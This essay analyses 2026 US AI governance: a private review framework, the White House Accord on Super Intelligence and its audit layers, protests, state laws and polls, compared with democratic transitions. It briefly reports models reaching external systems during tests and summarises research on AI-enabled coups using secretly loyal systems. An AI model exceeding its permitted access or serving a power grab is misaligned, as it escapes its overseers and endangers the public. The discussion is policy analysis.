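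Finally, generals who sign a pact can usually order their troops to respect it, but AI developers cannot be sure their models will act as promised. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached external systems during tests.

### The private framework of August 2026

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered officials to develop a way for the government to review frontier models. On August 4 the White House discussed the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the framework and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

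Outsiders know only what leaks and the June order have revealed. Developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the talks told Nolan that the last two criteria were not clearly defined. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the government may classify the tests used to decide. During the review, even the developer's staff may have limited access to the model.

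The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some observers thought this would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models with government approval. Nolan's source said only a few companies were present, and smaller laboratories worried that the rules would entrench the market leaders.

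Critics disagreed about whether the rules were too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that only the companies knew what was in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the rules a "de facto licensing regime." Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to take charge and co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to set up civilian-led oversight.

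Private talks were also common in transitions to democracy, but voters in Spain and Chile eventually saw the resulting constitutional text and could reject it. When an AI company keeps its rules private, outsiders cannot tell whether it has followed them.

### The Accord of September 29

Eight weeks later Trump and six companies signed a second agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump published this one. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI.

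The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On December 3 it agreed dates with the companies, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

| Layer | What the Accord asks for | Date set in December |
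|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
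| Board committee | Independent directors oversee the other three layers | "Aim" to review compliance by January 31, 2027 |

The party that signed as xAI in September appears as SpaceX in December. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also names xAI at the signing, while the White House's December statement and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) name SpaceX. SpaceX had bought xAI in February 2026, so the new name does not mean that a seventh company had joined. Nolan's account of the August meeting mentions neither company.

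The Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution," and praised the industry's "self-policing," according to *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026). The constitutions that ended transitions had courts to interpret them and procedures for amending them, and the Accord's reported terms include neither. Even Spain's Moncloa Pacts, only a temporary bargain, included penalties for companies that broke the wage limit.

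The participants already interpret the Accord differently. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so both sides can claim support for their reading. Uruguayans argued for decades about what their negotiators had promised in the 1984 agreement, which also did not address the most contentious issue.

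Auditing is the most concrete part of the agreement, but each company will hire its own auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but federal law regulates those auditors and punishes fraud. Government experts might provide a second check. However, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

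### Who was absent

No union, consumer group, state government or foreign government signed the Accord. Neither did Congress, smaller laboratories or the Chinese developers of open-weight models. Microsoft took part in the August meeting but was not one of the six signatories.

This affects both what the Accord covers and who can enforce it. None of the four layers deals with jobs, taxes or the ownership of AI companies. When Spain's government needed wage restraint in 1977, it had to offer social reforms in return, because the left had votes in parliament and influence over strikers. Nobody at the White House talks had a comparable reason to ask who gains from AI.

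The Accord joins a government with companies it wants to succeed, so it looks more like an agreement inside the ruling bloc than a transition pact, which joins rulers with their opposition. But the signatories disagree sharply, which weakens that comparison too. Amodei is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and some of Trump's supporters regard him as an enemy. An alliance between a company like his and groups outside the talks would resemble one between soft-liners and moderates, but no such alliance had produced an agreement by December 2026.

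### Campaigns, states and voters

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March by a broad group of organizations, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is part of the largest US union federation. Conservative and religious organizations, such as the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, also signed.

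Unions have cooperated with the companies as well as opposed them. In 2025 the teachers' federation accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. The funding could give the union a way to influence the companies, or make it more reluctant to confront them.

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a petition demanding a global AI slowdown through international agreements. Its backers are online creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total. That figure counts many people more than once, because they subscribe to several of the channels, and watching science videos isn't evidence that someone wants to slow down AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

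The most ambitious attempt at mass mobilization was a national walkout on October 20. Its organizer, Irreplaceable, had launched only that August. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded the group, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen among its partners. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported rallies in 50 cities and campuses, but only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of participants at one New York college.

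There is no reliable national count. If every site drew between 24 and 100 people, the total would have been between 1,200 and 5,000. Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the June 1982 march for a nuclear freeze, which it says brought a million people to Central Park. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) also looks to that movement for lessons. Even a movement of that size had mixed results. Voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot in 1982, but the Senate rejected it the following year. The superpowers agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in 1987, but historians disagree about how much credit the marchers deserve.

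State governments have achieved more than the marches. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. New York passed a similar law that December. These laws partly overlap with the Accord but are legally binding.

Federal politicians have tried to limit the states' role. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The White House (2026) later proposed to Congress a national policy framework for AI.

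Opponents of data centers have leverage because companies need permission to build. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted about $98 billion in US projects blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. By September 2026, Newsweek was describing a nationwide backlash that had forced candidates to deal with an unfamiliar issue. Most of these disputes concern water, electricity prices and noise, so winning one does not necessarily give residents a say over how companies train or use their models. Developers can also try to bypass a city that refuses permission. After Tucson's city council rejected a large project in August 2025, the developers pursued the same site outside the city's authority.

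Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported a month before the midterm elections that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. Democrats then swept the elections, according to a Fortune headline. The result is evidence that the balance of power in Washington can change soon after a deal, but not that voters gave a mandate on AI, because people vote for a party for many reasons. Competition with China had produced unusually broad agreement in Congress on AI legislation, so the change of majority may matter less than it would on a more partisan issue.

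### Opinion polls and public input

Polls show much wider support for restrictions than turnout at protests suggests. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. Team Human says 68% of respondents backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence in a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. That figure calls for caution because it comes from a campaign's summary of a poll that favors its position, and especially because it combines two policies. Neither figure measures how strongly people feel or whether the issue would change their vote.

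Companies have also asked the public for rules. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting principles, but had no obligation to use them in its products. Meta held a discussion of AI chatbots with people in four countries, and OpenAI paid ten teams to test democratic methods for deciding how AI should behave. In each case the company chose the topic and decided what to do with the answers.

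Taiwan's government came closer to giving such an exercise legal effect. In March 2024 it brought 447 people together online to discuss how to stop fraudulent advertising, much of which used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. That July, parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify advertisers. The participants could only advise, but the government they advised could make binding rules. Public proposals rarely changed the constitutions that Hudson studied, so it matters for AI whether anyone with the power to set rules has promised to respond to the public.

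### Would automation take away people's leverage?

Some researchers think the public's bargaining power may be temporary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy, pay taxes and fight. If AI can replace people in these roles, leaders will have less reason to listen to them, even if nobody seizes power or intends harm. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument, comparing the danger to the resource curse in oil states, where rulers can live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens.

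Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If wages shrank and AI companies' profits grew, a government would depend more on those companies for revenue and less on ordinary taxpayers.

Soldiers also matter because they can refuse to act. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to replace the many people whose cooperation a coup normally needs. They are especially concerned about systems that developers have secretly made loyal to one person. The Accord's reported terms do not mention this risk, although an external auditor could look for it.

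The history of transitions gives some support to these arguments. Polish strikes in 1988 led the communists to negotiate because the government needed the strikers' work. In Portugal in 1975, the government could not rely on soldiers to clear an occupied factory. Brazil's army and air force commanders testified that they had refused to join Bolsonaro's plot. Each of these refusals would have mattered less if machines could have replaced the people who refused. This assumes that the machines would have been reliable and under the rulers' control, which current AI systems are not.

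Voters can have political influence without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet they have defended their pensions successfully in most rich democracies. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. But pensioners are a minority among workers who expect to retire, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Neither case shows what would happen if most people lost their economic importance together. Votes also matter only if officials and security forces respect the result.

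Courts can also preserve legal terms after the group those terms protect has become weak. Judges in Spain and Brazil upheld the amnesties long after the armies had lost the power to defend them. But elected politicians removed Portugal's Council of the Revolution and Chile's appointed senators once they had the votes and a reason to do so. A legal guarantee for workers would be similarly vulnerable if the companies it restrained came to dominate politics.

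Governments' control over building sites may fade more slowly than it seems. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain," in which a company has the advantage before it invests but loses some of that advantage afterward, because it cannot move a mine or a factory. A finished data center is also hard to move, so a government can still tax it or regulate its electricity supply. The companies' main defense is to spread their data centers across many places that compete for them.

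AI companies also depend on their own staff, at least for now. More than 1,300 employees have asked governments to make a slowdown possible, according to Team Human. Two earlier episodes suggest that employee pressure can be strong but that its results may not last. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They used their power to bring him back, but they might not use it to restrain a chief executive. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a military contract. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

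If a group has leverage now but is losing it, the form of a deal matters as much as its generosity. Suppose a union can cost a company 10 a year by striking, but only for the next five years, after which machines can do its members' work. The company offers 4 a year for 20 years in return for labor peace. The payments would total 80, but the union should count on only 20, because after the fifth year the company can stop paying without fearing a strike. If the company instead gave the members shares that paid 2 a year, they would receive 40 over the 20 years. The company would rather give up 40 than lose 50 to strikes. The union should insist on the shares, provided courts will still protect its members' property once strikes no longer hurt the company.

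This reasoning follows Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which crowds have a temporary advantage. It also shares that model's main weakness, since any institution needs someone who can defend it later.

### Questions from the transition record

Iakovlev, Kadivar and Dahl et al. studied dictatorships, not AI, so applying their findings to AI is an extrapolation. It is most useful for identifying what is missing from the present bargaining over AI.

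Iakovlev's finding about unions raises the question of whether any organization can both threaten the AI companies and keep its side of a bargain. Most groups trying to influence AI policy can do only the first. Team Human's creators can reach a huge audience but cannot promise that it will accept a compromise. No organization speaks for all the employees who could disrupt a laboratory, and residents who can block a data center cannot commit the next town to accepting one.

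Unions are the strongest candidates, though mainly within their own industries. SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023 and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of actors. It could both stop production and send its members back to work once it had a contract. Hollywood studios needed those actors, but a company training a frontier model does not directly depend on actors, teachers or nurses. Their unions would have more influence over how employers use AI than over how companies develop it.

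Kadivar's work suggests looking at how long a movement lasts and what organizations it builds, as well as at the size of its largest march. Irreplaceable is too new to assess this way. Torrez (2026) reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that the September 17 protest also drew about two dozen people. The two reported counts from that city therefore show no growth, though two small events with different targets are weak evidence of a trend. Local campaigns against data centers may be doing more to build lasting organizations, because residents have a specific decision to fight and a council to lobby.

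Even a long campaign might not repeat the successes of the 1980s and 1990s. Dahl et al. found that the effect of protest varied by period, which is a reason to distrust any fixed rule about how many marchers are enough, though the finding doesn't directly apply to campaigns for regulation in a democracy.

The Accord should be easy to reopen, since Congress can override it by law and the companies can abandon it just as easily. Arrangements that grow up around the agreements may be harder to change. Chile's binomial system lasted until 2015 because incumbents in both coalitions benefited from it. If government reviews gave the largest companies an advantage with customers, those companies would have a similar reason to defend them, whether or not the reviews made AI safer. A federal law that blocked state rules would remove another way to revise the terms.

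The new Congress will meet in early January 2027, before the companies' boards are due to review compliance. A majority in either chamber can hold hearings and demand documents from the companies and their auditors. To turn the Accord into law, Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
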